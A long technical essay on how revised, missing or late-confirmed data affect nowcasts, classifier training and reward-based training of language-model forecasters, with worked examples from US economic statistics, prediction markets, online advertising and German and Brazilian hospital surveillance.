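*Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) used a chain-ladder method on the same German surveillance data. Like baselinenowcast, its model can't produce a nowcast below the reported count. This simplification is reasonable as long as hospitals withdraw few reports.

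Withdrawals matter more for labels than for counts. Suppose a register first lists 100 cases, and officials later add 30 and withdraw 10. The final count is 120, so multiplying the first count by 1.2 gives the right total. But a classifier trained on the first list would learn from 40 wrong labels, with 30 positives labelled negative and 10 negatives labelled positive. If officials had instead added 10 and withdrawn 10, the count would have stayed at 100, but 20 labels would still have been wrong.

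### News and noise

Analysts can adjust for a revision in advance only if they can predict some of it. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) tested whether revisions to US gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output, were predictable. They distinguished two extreme cases. Let X be the first figure, Y the final figure and R = Y − X the revision.

If revisions are news, X is already the best forecast of Y that the available information allows. The revision comes only from information that arrived later, so it has no correlation with the first figure:

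Cov(R, X) = 0 and Var(Y) = Var(X) + Var(R).

If revisions are noise, the first figure is the final figure plus a measurement error e, which is unrelated to the final figure. Then X = Y + e and R = −e, so

Cov(R, Y) = 0 and Var(X) = Var(Y) + Var(R).

Final figures therefore vary more than first figures under news, and less under noise. Two regressions on past data test the same conditions:

R = a + bX + residual

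R = c + dY + residual

News implies that a and b are zero. Noise implies that d is zero, and c as well if the errors average out.

Only the first regression can help an analyst today, because Y is still unknown. It predicts a final figure of X + a + bX. Under news this is just X, and there is nothing to correct. Under noise, Cov(R, X) = −Var(e), so

b = −Var(e) / [Var(Y) + Var(e)],

which is negative. The analyst should move an unusually high or low first figure towards the average. Suppose growth averages 2%, final growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. Then b = −1/5, and a first figure of 7%, which is 5 points above average, becomes a best estimate of 6%. The improvement is modest: the typical error falls from 1 point to about 0.9.

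A raw count of recent cases is too low by a roughly predictable proportion, so it fits neither description. A good nowcast corrects for the predictable shortfall, and the remaining error should behave like news. An analyst can check this by regressing past nowcast errors on the nowcasts.

Mankiw and Shapiro compared five successive estimates of GNP for each of 29 quarters, from late 1975 to the end of 1982. The revision to real annualised growth between the estimate published 15 days after a quarter ended and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. When the early estimate showed no growth, the final figure still had an 18% chance of exceeding 2%.

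Yet the revisions looked like news, meaning information that wasn't available when the earlier estimates were made. The standard deviation of nominal growth rose from 4.0 points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the final ones. The last revision had a statistically significant correlation of 0.55 with the final figure. Its correlation with the figure it replaced was 0.24, which wasn't statistically significant. Interest rates and stock returns didn't predict the revisions. One small revision, between the estimates at 45 and 75 days, was partly predictable.

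This is stronger evidence against pure noise than for pure news. With 29 quarters, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests could have missed a modest predictable component. Mankiw and Shapiro caution that the small sample weakens some of their tests.

Early figures for the US money stock, by contrast, behaved more like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the agencies' procedures may explain the difference. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis met to adjust the GNP estimates before publishing them, while the Federal Reserve, which both measured and controlled the money stock, may have been reluctant to use its discretion. If so, a correction that works for one agency's figures may fail for another's, or stop working when an agency changes its procedures.

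### The missing jobs of 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates employment from a monthly survey of employers and revises each month's estimate twice as more answers arrive. Once a year it also compares the survey with a much fuller count from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file. The resulting correction is called the benchmark revision.

US jobs figures were politically sensitive in 2025. The Structured Finance Association's *Payrolls Revised Down 911,000 Jobs* (2025) describes the downward monthly revisions for May and June as significant. Fortune (2025) reported that President Donald Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after the disappointing jobs report for July.

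A much larger correction came in September. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. The bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final revision at 862,000, or 0.5%. Benchmark revisions over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2%, ignoring direction, and the largest was 0.3%. With seasonal adjustment, the final revision was 898,000, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. A forecasting question about "the 2025 benchmark revision" could therefore have three defensible answers.

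Half a per cent of total employment is large compared with the change in employment, which is the figure most people follow. Reuters reported that BLS's final revision cut the estimate of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. A system trained on the earlier estimate would have learned from a figure more than three times the revised one.

Two large revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of a stable bias. Sheehan, in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, writes that payroll figures have a strong tendency to be revised downwards, and gives final revisions of −598,000 for 2024 and −898,000 for 2025. A forecaster who used the average of those two to correct the next year's figure in advance would have subtracted about 750,000 jobs, but the preliminary revision for March 2026 was only −79,000. That comparison is provisional because BLS will not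 publish the final revision until February 2027.

### October 2025

A 43-day shutdown of the US government, which ended on 12 November 2025, stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from collecting data in October. BLS announced that it would publish the October payroll figures with November's but would not collect the October household survey retroactively. That survey produces the unemployment rate, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. McEntarfer, the former BLS commissioner, explained that firms could still supply their October payroll data, whereas BLS could not run the household survey after the fact.

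Some price data were also lost. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported that BLS cancelled the October consumer price index (CPI) report because it could not recover some of the prices. BLS planned to publish the October values it could still obtain with the November report. That report left out one-month changes for November wherever the October value was missing. Each missing October value therefore removed two monthly changes, from September to October and from October to November.

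The US Treasury still needed a number. It pays interest and principal on about $2 trillion of inflation-protected bonds according to the CPI, and its rules already covered a missing report. NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* explains the formula: take the latest index and let it grow for one month at the pace of the latest 12-month change. In symbols,

October index = September index × (1 + annual inflation to September)^(1/12).

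The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* announced an index value of 325.604 for its payments. This is the September index of 324.800 increased by 0.248%, the monthly growth rate equivalent to annual inflation of about 3.0% to September.

The substitute was a sensible way to settle payments, but it is a poor measure of October's prices. The November index, which BLS did measure, was 324.122, according to TreasuryDirect's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025). A series that includes both figures shows a fall of 0.46% in a single month, and nobody can tell how much of that fall was real. Measured from September, the index fell 0.21% over two months.

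Users of the substitute also have different rules on whether an official figure would replace it. The Treasury will keep its value even if BLS later publishes an official one, according to The Dallas Express. CRSP (2025), a provider of financial research data, put the same 325.604 into its database but would replace it if BLS released an October number. The values in the two datasets could therefore differ later, even if both organizations follow their stated rules.

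### How the markets settled

The prediction market Polymarket sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated answer is correct. One question was what annual inflation to October 2025 would be. The rules, preserved in Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October?*, named the October CPI report as the source and had no provision for a report that never appeared. Even so, the contract for 3.0% last traded at 99.9 cents, so traders were almost certain it would win.

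That was September's annual rate. Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) calculated that the Treasury's substitute implied 3.1% for October. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that the contract for 0.3% reached 100 cents on a related question about monthly inflation. The Treasury's 0.248% would have rounded to 0.2%, although it lacked the seasonal adjustment that the question required. The prices suggest that Polymarket settled the annual question with September's figure and didn't use the Treasury's number for either question.

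Other Polymarket questions did have a fallback. The rules in Struct's *Will the September 2025 unemployment rate be 4.4%?* used the first release and ignored revisions. If BLS had published nothing by the scheduled date of the next month's report, the market would use the rate for the last available month. This is clearer, but the shutdown made the word "scheduled" ambiguous. BLS published September's rate on 20 November, and October's report would normally have come out in early November. If "scheduled" meant the original date, the market should already have settled on August's rate.

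Carrying an old figure forward lets a market pay its traders, but the resulting scores don't measure how well forecasters predicted the missing figure. On the October question, a forecaster who expected inflation to stay at 3.0% did well, and so did one who knew nothing about prices but correctly guessed how the platform would handle the missing figure.

### When the definition changes

A new case definition changes what is counted, unlike a revision, which gives a new value for the same quantity. Totals counted under the old and new definitions are therefore not comparable, even when both are complete.

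The number of COVID-19 cases in Brazilian hospital records depends on how a case is defined. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID-19 Positives* counted patients with a positive antigen or PCR test, which gave about 1.2 million cases over four years. The official final diagnosis in the same database gave about 1.5 million. The researchers chose the test results because they assumed these would arrive sooner. The two definitions existed side by side, but a data team that switched from test results to final diagnoses midway would see cases rise by about a quarter without any change in the epidemic.

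A nowcasting model could treat such a jump as faster reporting or a new wave. The usual remedy is to apply both definitions to the same period and estimate a conversion factor. In Brazil, the test-based total was 80% of the official one, so multiplying test-based totals by 1.25 would convert them to official ones, as long as the ratio held steady. This doesn't work for individual labels, because the factor doesn't show which patients would change category. To relabel patients, the data team needs evidence such as their test results and symptoms.

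Even careful conversion of old figures to consistent definitions can leave test results in doubt. Mankiw and Shapiro used GNP series that the Bureau of Economic Analysis had recalculated this way. When they extended their data back to 1968, some tests rejected the news hypothesis. They suspected conversion errors, but could not rule out that the agency's methods had improved since then.

### Keeping every vintage

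An analyst can study revisions only if somebody saved the earlier figures. Germany's public archive of SARI data holds snapshots from 28 September 2023 onwards. For earlier months of that year, Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle could reconstruct the national totals from PDF reports, but not the figures by age group, so they had to assume that reporting delays were the same for every age group.

The simplest safeguard is never to overwrite a value. Each new figure gets its own row, with the date it appeared, its source, the definition in force and its status. For the US figures, part of such a record would look like this:

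| Quantity and period | Date of entry | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark revision, March 2025, unadjusted | 9 September 2025 | −911,000 | Preliminary |
| Benchmark revision, March 2025, unadjusted | 11 February 2026 | −862,000 | Final |
| Unemployment rate, October 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None | Never collected |
| CPI, October 2025 | 21 November 2025 | None | Report cancelled |
| CPI, October 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 325.604 | Treasury substitute |

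The status column keeps missing values from being treated as zeros and substitutes from being treated as measurements. It also lets a developer exclude both from training.

Anyone who writes a forecasting question or an evaluation plan must also decide which version of a figure counts. Using the first release allows forecasts to be scored quickly, but it can reward the wrong one. If first figures are typically 79% of final ones, as with German SARI, a forecaster who correctly expects 1,000 admissions will score worse than one who predicts 790. Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle used a rolling target, like the one tried on the German COVID-19 nowcasts. They scored each week against its value four weeks after first publication, so the resulting series matched no single public release.

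The last decision is what to do if the source publishes nothing. For the October inflation question, a complete rule might have read: "The answer is the annual change in the unadjusted CPI for October 2025, as BLS first publishes it. Later revisions do not count. If BLS has published no figure by 31 December 2025, the question is void." A bond issuer needs a substitute value because it can't void a payment, but an evaluator can usually drop the question, and should do so when the reason the figure is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. If an agency is more likely to withhold bad figures than good ones, dropping those questions makes the remaining sample too favourable, and the evaluator should report how many questions were void and why.

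## Training classifiers on outcomes that may still be confirmed

A classifier estimates the probability that a case belongs to a category. Training one requires a label for every case, so a nowcast of the total is not enough. The simplest approach is to label every unconfirmed case as negative. Some of these cases will later be confirmed as positive, and these fake negatives affect the model predictably.

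Most research on this problem comes from online advertising. Advertisers often pay only when a person who clicked an ad goes on to buy something, which the industry calls a conversion. The purchase can come weeks after the click, but the advertising company has to estimate the probability of a purchase every time it bids for ad space. Here each click is a case, a purchase confirms it, and the delay is the time between the two.

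### What a model learns from fake negatives

Take a group of cases with identical features, and let p be the probability that such a case will eventually be confirmed. If the developer assigns labels after a window of d days, the share of positive labels will be

q = p × F(d).

Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, start from the same relation. Suppose the model predicts a probability s for these cases. Its average log loss, a standard training penalty, is

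−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

which is lowest when s = q. The average squared error, q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², is also lowest at s = q. A flexible model with plenty of data will therefore predict p × F(d) instead of p, and more data of the same kind will only bring it closer to the wrong number.

If F(d) is the same for every case, all predictions are too low by the same factor, so the ranking is still right and dividing the predictions by F(d) corrects them. If F(d) differs between groups, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose two groups both have a 10% risk, but the institution confirms 90% of the first group's events within the window and 30% of the second's. The model will predict 9% for the first group and 3% for the second. Even if the second group's true risk were 20%, the model would predict 6% and still rank it below the first.

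*Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the distribution of delays between click and conversion is different for every advertiser, often has a long tail and can change over time. In data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao, users who bought more often also bought sooner after clicking (Luo, Xv and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*). Labelling pending cases as negative would therefore exaggerate how much more often these users buy than everyone else.

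Recent cases in a training set have had less time to be confirmed than older ones, so any feature that appears only in recent cases will seem to carry a low risk. New campaigns made up 11.3% of the traffic in one advertising dataset that Yasui and colleagues mention, and a model trained on unconfirmed clicks would underrate them. For the same reason, patients at a newly opened clinic would seem unusually healthy.

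### Waiting before assigning a label

Developers can reduce mislabeling by waiting longer before they label each example. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. A developer who waits two weeks will therefore still mislabel 13% of the clicks that lead to conversions, and the model will have no training data on campaigns or products launched in the meantime.

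Researchers who predict software defects face much longer delays. Their models estimate the chance that a commit, which is a change submitted to a program, introduces a defect. *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual rule for labelling commits. A commit is labelled defective as soon as someone traces a defect to it, and clean if nobody has done so by the end of a waiting period. If someone traces a defect to a clean commit later, its label changes to defective.

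A common waiting period is 90 days. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) quotes an earlier study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that found discovery delays from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good trade-off between correct labels and recent data. However, in a project with a median delay of 90 days, F(90) is 0.5, so the rule initially labels half of the commits with discoverable defects as clean. Waiting several years would fix most of those labels, but Sahar and colleagues cite evidence that defect prediction models typically lose predictive power after one year.

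The wait must apply to positive cases as well as negative ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 old cases, 100 of them positive, and 500 recent cases, 30 of them already confirmed positive. Adding the 30 confirmed cases but not the 470 pending ones raises the share of positives from 10% to 12.6%. A training set assembled on a single day under the software rule would have this imbalance, and a set of forecasting questions can have it too if the developer discards the unresolved ones.

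Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, measured the effect in Criteo data, where 4.9% of ad views led to a purchase. Several of their comparison models used data from recent buyers but not recent non-buyers. One of these was a random forest whose average predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points, nearly always too high. A neural network had the same problem, and correcting only the overall level of its predictions closed almost all of its gap with the best model in the study.

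When a market changes quickly, recent but incomplete labels can be better than complete old ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, predicted how much Taobao users would spend in the seven days after a click. About 40% of the final amount came immediately and over 60% within a day. A model that learned from each purchase as it happened reached an AUC of 0.8165, versus 0.8055 for one that waited the full seven days. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The waiting model was also updated only once a day, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the wait. Spending on Taobao changes from hour to hour, and recent labels would help less in predicting outcomes that change more slowly.

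### Modelling the outcome and the delay together

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, avoided a fixed window by adding a second model, which predicts the delay. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, write out the likelihood for this approach. A case confirmed after delay d contributes

p × f(d),

where f(d) is the probability density of that delay. A case that is still unconfirmed after an elapsed time e contributes

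1 − p + p × [1 − F(e)].

The 1 − p is the probability that the case is truly negative, and the rest is the probability that it is positive but not yet confirmed. For a case from this morning, F(e) is close to 0 and the expression is close to 1 whatever p is, so the case barely affects training. As the case ages without confirmation, F(e) approaches 1 and the expression gradually falls to 1 − p, the usual contribution of a negative label.

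The same reasoning gives the current probability for a single pending case:

p × [1 − F(e)] / [1 − p × F(e)].

Suppose p = 0.10 and 60% of confirmations arrive within the time that has passed. Of 1,000 such cases, 100 will eventually be confirmed and 60 already have been. That leaves 940 pending cases, of which 40 will be confirmed, so the probability for each is 40/940, or about 4.3%. Labelling the pending cases negative would set that probability to zero. Yoshikawa and Imai's training algorithm alternates between calculating these probabilities and refitting both models to them.

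Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, whose rate can depend on the features of the case. A single exponential would fit the Criteo delays badly. If it were set so that half of the conversions arrived within a day, it would put only 3% in the first hour and almost none after two weeks, but the true figures were 30% and 13%. Letting the rate vary between cases helps, but it can't reproduce the 24-hour cycle that Yasui and colleagues found in the delays. Safari, Altman and Loughin point out in *Display advertising* (2017) that nobody knew how Chapelle's estimator would perform when delays were not exponential. Yoshikawa and Imai replaced the exponential with a flexible curve built from many small bumps along the time axis, which predicted conversions better on real data.

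A flexible model of confirmation delays can't make up for missing history. Suppose the oldest cases are 30 days old and 5% of them have been confirmed. The share that will eventually be confirmed could be 5%, with every confirmation already in, or 10%, with half of the confirmations taking longer than 30 days. Both fit the data equally well, so the estimate depends on what the developer assumes about delays longer than 30 days.

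A delay model also has practical drawbacks. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers discard the delay model after training, and argues that running one would make a production system much more expensive and complex.

### Weighting the labels

Importance weighting keeps the provisional labels but changes how much each one counts in training. Yasui and colleagues call the mismatch between provisional and mature labels a "feedback shift". Their method gives each positive label a weight of 1/F and each negative label a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − pF), which is the probability that a case labeled negative is truly negative. The following example applies these weights to the two groups with equal risk, each with 1,000 cases.

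| | Fast confirmation | Slow confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Positive labels | 90 | 30 |
| Weight of each positive | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Negative labels | 910 | 970 |
| Weight of each negative | 0.989 | 0.928 |
| Weighted positives | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted negatives | 900 | 900 |

Both groups now have the correct weighted risk of 10%. But the weights depend on p, which the developer is trying to estimate. Yasui and colleagues address this by treating an earlier date, such as seven days ago, as the deadline and checking which of the cases pending then have since been confirmed. They train two auxiliary models on this history. One estimates the chance that a true positive has already been confirmed, and the other estimates the chance that a pending case is truly negative.

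This method doesn't need a formula for the delay distribution, but it assumes that recent delays resemble earlier ones and that nearly all confirmations arrive before the labels are checked. The second assumption was false for Criteo, which tracked clicks for 30 days, but changing the pretend deadline from one day to seven barely changed the results. Weighting also becomes noisy when F is small. At F = 0.05, each confirmed case counts 20 times. If a group has no confirmations yet, there is nothing to weight.

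On the Criteo data, weighting gave a log loss of 0.3928, compared with 0.3989 for Chapelle's method and 0.4076 with no correction. Training with weighting took about 2 hours, compared with 140 for Chapelle's method. Yasui and colleagues also ran a 14-day live test on about a million ad displays. Conversions rose by 31% and spending by 28%, while the cost per conversion fell by 2%, which was not statistically significant. The uncorrected model bid too little because its predictions were too low, so most of the extra conversions probably came from spending more. The live test used a campaign with a seven-day conversion window. In offline tests on campaigns with one-day and three-day windows, the improvement was not statistically significant.

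Systems that learn continuously often record a pending case as negative, then add a positive copy if the outcome is confirmed. With p = 0.10 and F = 0.6, 1,000 cases eventually produce 1,040 records, of which 100 are positive. The apparent risk is 9.6%, close to the true 10%. The error is larger for common outcomes. With p = 0.5 and F = 0.3, the apparent risk is 37% instead of 50%. Luo and colleagues describe weights that correct for the duplicates.

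### Influence functions and time buckets

Once a late confirmation has arrived, the developer could correct the label and retrain the model, but retraining a large model every day is expensive. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate what retraining would have done. An influence function approximates how a model's parameters would change if one training example changed. For n training cases, the approximate change is

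−(1/n) × H⁻¹ × (sum of new gradients − sum of old gradients).

The gradients show which way each corrected case pushes the parameters under its new and old labels. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, converts that push into a change in the parameters.

Ding and colleagues trained a neural network on 3 million Criteo clicks and tested it about ten days later.

| Method | AUC | Log loss |
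|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8353 | 0.4187 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.8355 | 0.4152 |
| Feedback-shift weighting | 0.8369 | 0.4020 |
| Influence functions | 0.8411 | 0.3958 |
| Full retraining | 0.8419 | 0.3930 |

The update took 15 seconds, compared with more than 22 minutes to train the original model, and performed almost as well as full retraining. The comparison with weighting is less fair, because the influence method used confirmations that arrived between training and testing, whereas weighting had to estimate them in advance. When that gap was five days instead of ten, the influence method's lead in AUC over weighting shrank from 0.0042 to 0.0011. Influence functions can use newly arrived labels with little compute, but they don't help with cases that are still pending.

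Tejera Vicente and colleagues took a different approach, dividing a 12-day window into four time buckets. For each bucket, a separate output of the network estimates the hazard, the chance of a purchase in that bucket if there hasn't been one yet. Each output trains on the latest cases old enough for its own bucket, so the developer doesn't have to wait 12 days to learn about quick purchases. If the hazards are h₁ to h₄, the overall probability of a purchase is

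1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

The multi-task model also learns to predict clicks, which are much more common than purchases and so give it more to learn from. On Criteo data, its log loss was 0.1215, against 0.1221 for feedback-shift weighting with a similar network. Scores varied by about 0.009 between test periods, so the two methods are effectively tied. The model also beat simpler baselines on two private datasets, but fewer than 1% of the training cases there were still partly pending, so those results are weak evidence of how well it handles delay.

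### When a confirmed label flips back

All the methods so far treat a confirmation as final, but customers sometimes return goods. Luo and colleagues call a purchase that the customer keeps a net conversion. The label starts as negative, becomes positive when the customer buys, and returns to negative if the customer gets a refund. The label for a diagnosis that a hospital later withdraws changes in the same way.

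Delayed purchases make the count of net conversions too low, while delayed refunds make it too high. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clicks will lead to a purchase and that customers will return 30% of those purchases. So far, 60 purchases have happened, and 9 of the 18 refunds due on them have been made. The data show 51 net conversions, but the final number will be 70. Of those 51, 9 will become negatives, and 28 of the clicks without a purchase so far will become net conversions.

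Luo and colleagues released CASCADE, a dataset of 41 million Taobao clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. They oversampled customers who often ask for refunds, so the refund rate is not typical. They first compared two simple approaches. A model that predicted net conversions directly overestimated them by 24%. Multiplying separate predictions for the probability of a purchase and the probability of no refund cut the overestimate to 4%.

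Their full method, TESLA, uses importance weights to correct for the delays in both purchases and refunds. Its AUC for net conversions was 0.7588, compared with 0.7552 for the best competing method, 0.7353 for a model with no updates and 0.7643 for one with complete labels from the start. Little of the gain over the best competing method came from correcting for the delays, since a version with both corrections but fully separate purchase and refund models scored 0.7555. Most of the rest came from letting the two models share some parameters and from an extra training objective that rewards correct ranking.

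TESLA's success also depends on a cut-off. In the main test, a refund counted only if it came within three days of the purchase. TESLA still outperformed an earlier method with limits of five and seven days, but these are much shorter than the years it can take for a court judgment to be overturned.

### Beyond advertising

These methods are unusually easy to test in advertising. The company decides how long to track a click, so the test labels are complete by definition. It also has millions of cases and records nearly every purchase automatically. If confirmation takes two years, the pretend deadline of Yasui and colleagues would have to be about two years ago, and the institution might have changed its procedures since then. A register with a few dozen confirmed cases couldn't support a separate delay model for each type of case.

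These methods also can't recover events that institutions never confirm, such as the mother's measles in Geze Gofa. In each method, p is the probability that an event is eventually confirmed, which can be much lower than the probability that it occurred.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) compared 15 classifiers that learn continuously, using other kinds of data, including credit-card fraud, electricity prices and insect recordings. It studied two remedies: re-evaluation, which makes a new prediction for a pending case after other labels have updated the model, and oversampling, which adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome. Re-evaluation recovered some of the lost accuracy when the data were changing but had no effect when they were stable. Oversampling added a detectable benefit in only one configuration of the real datasets. The delays were simulated and identical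 for every case, so the tests couldn't reproduce the false ranking that appears when groups have different values of F.

### What delay costs an online learner

In online learning, a system makes a series of decisions and learns from their outcomes as it goes. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is its total loss minus the loss it would have had by always making the single choice that turned out best overall. When feedback is prompt, standard algorithms keep regret below c√T after T decisions, where c is a constant, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern.

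Now suppose that each outcome arrives just in time for the decision m steps later. One solution is to run m copies of the algorithm in rotation. Each copy makes every m-th decision, so it always has its last outcome before its next turn. Each copy makes T/m decisions and has regret of at most c√(T/m), which gives a total of

m × c√(T/m) = c√(mT).

The delay has multiplied the bound by √m. If outcomes arrive 100 decisions late, it is ten times as high.

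In a bandit problem, the system sees the outcome only of the option it chooses. Delay does less harm here when each option has a fixed probability of success and delays don't depend on the outcome. The system can store each option's outcomes and supply them to an ordinary bandit algorithm as needed. If the algorithm selects an option with no stored outcome, the system keeps choosing that option until one arrives. If at most m outcomes are pending at any time, the system chooses each option at most m more times than the algorithm does. With two treatments that succeed 50% and 40% of the time, a delay of 100 patients adds at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 expected failures, however long the trial lasts.

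These arguments fail when the delay depends on the outcome, because the outcomes reported so far are no longer a fair sample. Suppose a treatment works for 50 of 100 patients, and doctors have reported 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes. The reported success rate is 15/(15 + 45) = 25%. Waiting would solve this if every outcome were reported by a known deadline, but in advertising no one reports that a customer has decided not to buy. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) studies this setting with a bandit model based on Chapelle's framework.

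A system that counts a missing confirmation as a failure can keep choosing the worse option indefinitely. Suppose ad A leads to a purchase 10% of the time and 30% of those purchases arrive within the window, while ad B leads to a purchase 6% of the time and 90% arrive within the window. The observed rates are 3% for A and 5.4% for B. The system will settle on B and lose an average of 4 purchases per 100 displays, so its regret grows in proportion to T. To correct the mistake it would need F for each ad, but once it stops showing A, it stops collecting the late purchases that show how long A's buyers take.

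## Rewarding language models after events resolve

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also learn from outcomes that are confirmed late. Unlike the classifiers that predict purchases, they write out their reasoning before giving a probability, and developers have few examples of correct reasoning about the future to train them on. Reinforcement learning works without such examples because it needs only a score for the final forecast, which developers can calculate once the event resolves.

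### From forecast to update

Training starts with a question that has a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. The model receives some relevant news, or searches for it, and reasons its way to a probability. It does this several times for each question, and the developer stores every attempt, known as a trajectory. When the outcome is available, a separate program or model called the resolver records it as y = 1 for yes or y = 0 for no. A trajectory that ended in the forecast p then earns a reward, usually one of these two:

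Brier reward = −(p − y)²

log reward = ln p if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it did not

Both are proper scoring rules.

The training algorithm then compares the group of trajectories for each question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, a trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update makes a trajectory's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The table shows the advantages under the Brier reward for four forecasts of an event whose true probability is 30%.

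| Forecast | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

If the event happens, the update strengthens the 80% forecast most, although it is the worst of the four. Levy (2026) similarly notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a model never earns the maximum reward for correctly giving a one-in-six chance of rolling a 6. The forecasts nearest the truth earn the most reward only on average over many questions, so this training needs many outcomes.

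The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can teach overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast earns 0.01 more than the other if the event happens and 0.19 less if it does not. It earns 0.01 less on average, so training should discourage it. After the division, however, the gain and the loss are the same size, and training favors the 100% forecast because the gain occurs nine times out of ten.

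Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw this overconfidence in a 14-billion-parameter model. After training with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers included gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Adding penalties for such text made it less common.

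The choice between the two rewards seems to matter less. If a model gives a 0.1% chance to something that then happens, it loses about 1 point under the Brier reward and 6.9 under the log reward. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), training was more stable with the Brier reward, possibly because Brier penalties are bounded. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the same model with five proper rewards on 7,076 questions. On 965 new questions, the Brier-trained version had a Brier score of 0.1648 and the log-trained version 0.1653, down from 0.1861 before training. The log-trained version had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened) of 0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier-trained version. The main comparison used only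 one training run per reward, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Replaying the past

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that waiting for events to resolve makes training too slow. Most developers replay the past instead. A language model's training data stop at a certain date, so later events are new to the model even when the developer knows how they ended. The developer chooses a forecast date, gives the model only information published by then, and calculates the reward immediately. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 questions for this kind of training from 248,000 news articles. Replay is only sound if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model, which is hard to guarantee.

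In a 2025 study, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a language model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then added about 100,000 questions generated by software. They kept the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes themselves. On 1,265 later questions, an ensemble of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which is probably a much larger model. Polymarket's prices were far better, at 0.151. The ensemble's expected calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1.

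In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log reward to train Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on 5,120 questions. All the questions were generated, and their forecast dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which training did not change, resolved them using news from after the forecast date, without seeing the forecasts. The researchers discarded any question it could not resolve with high confidence. They tested the trained model on later questions, some of them from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

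| Test questions | Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | Before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Larger untrained model | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 generated | Before training | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | After training | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Larger untrained model | 0.226 | 0.170 |

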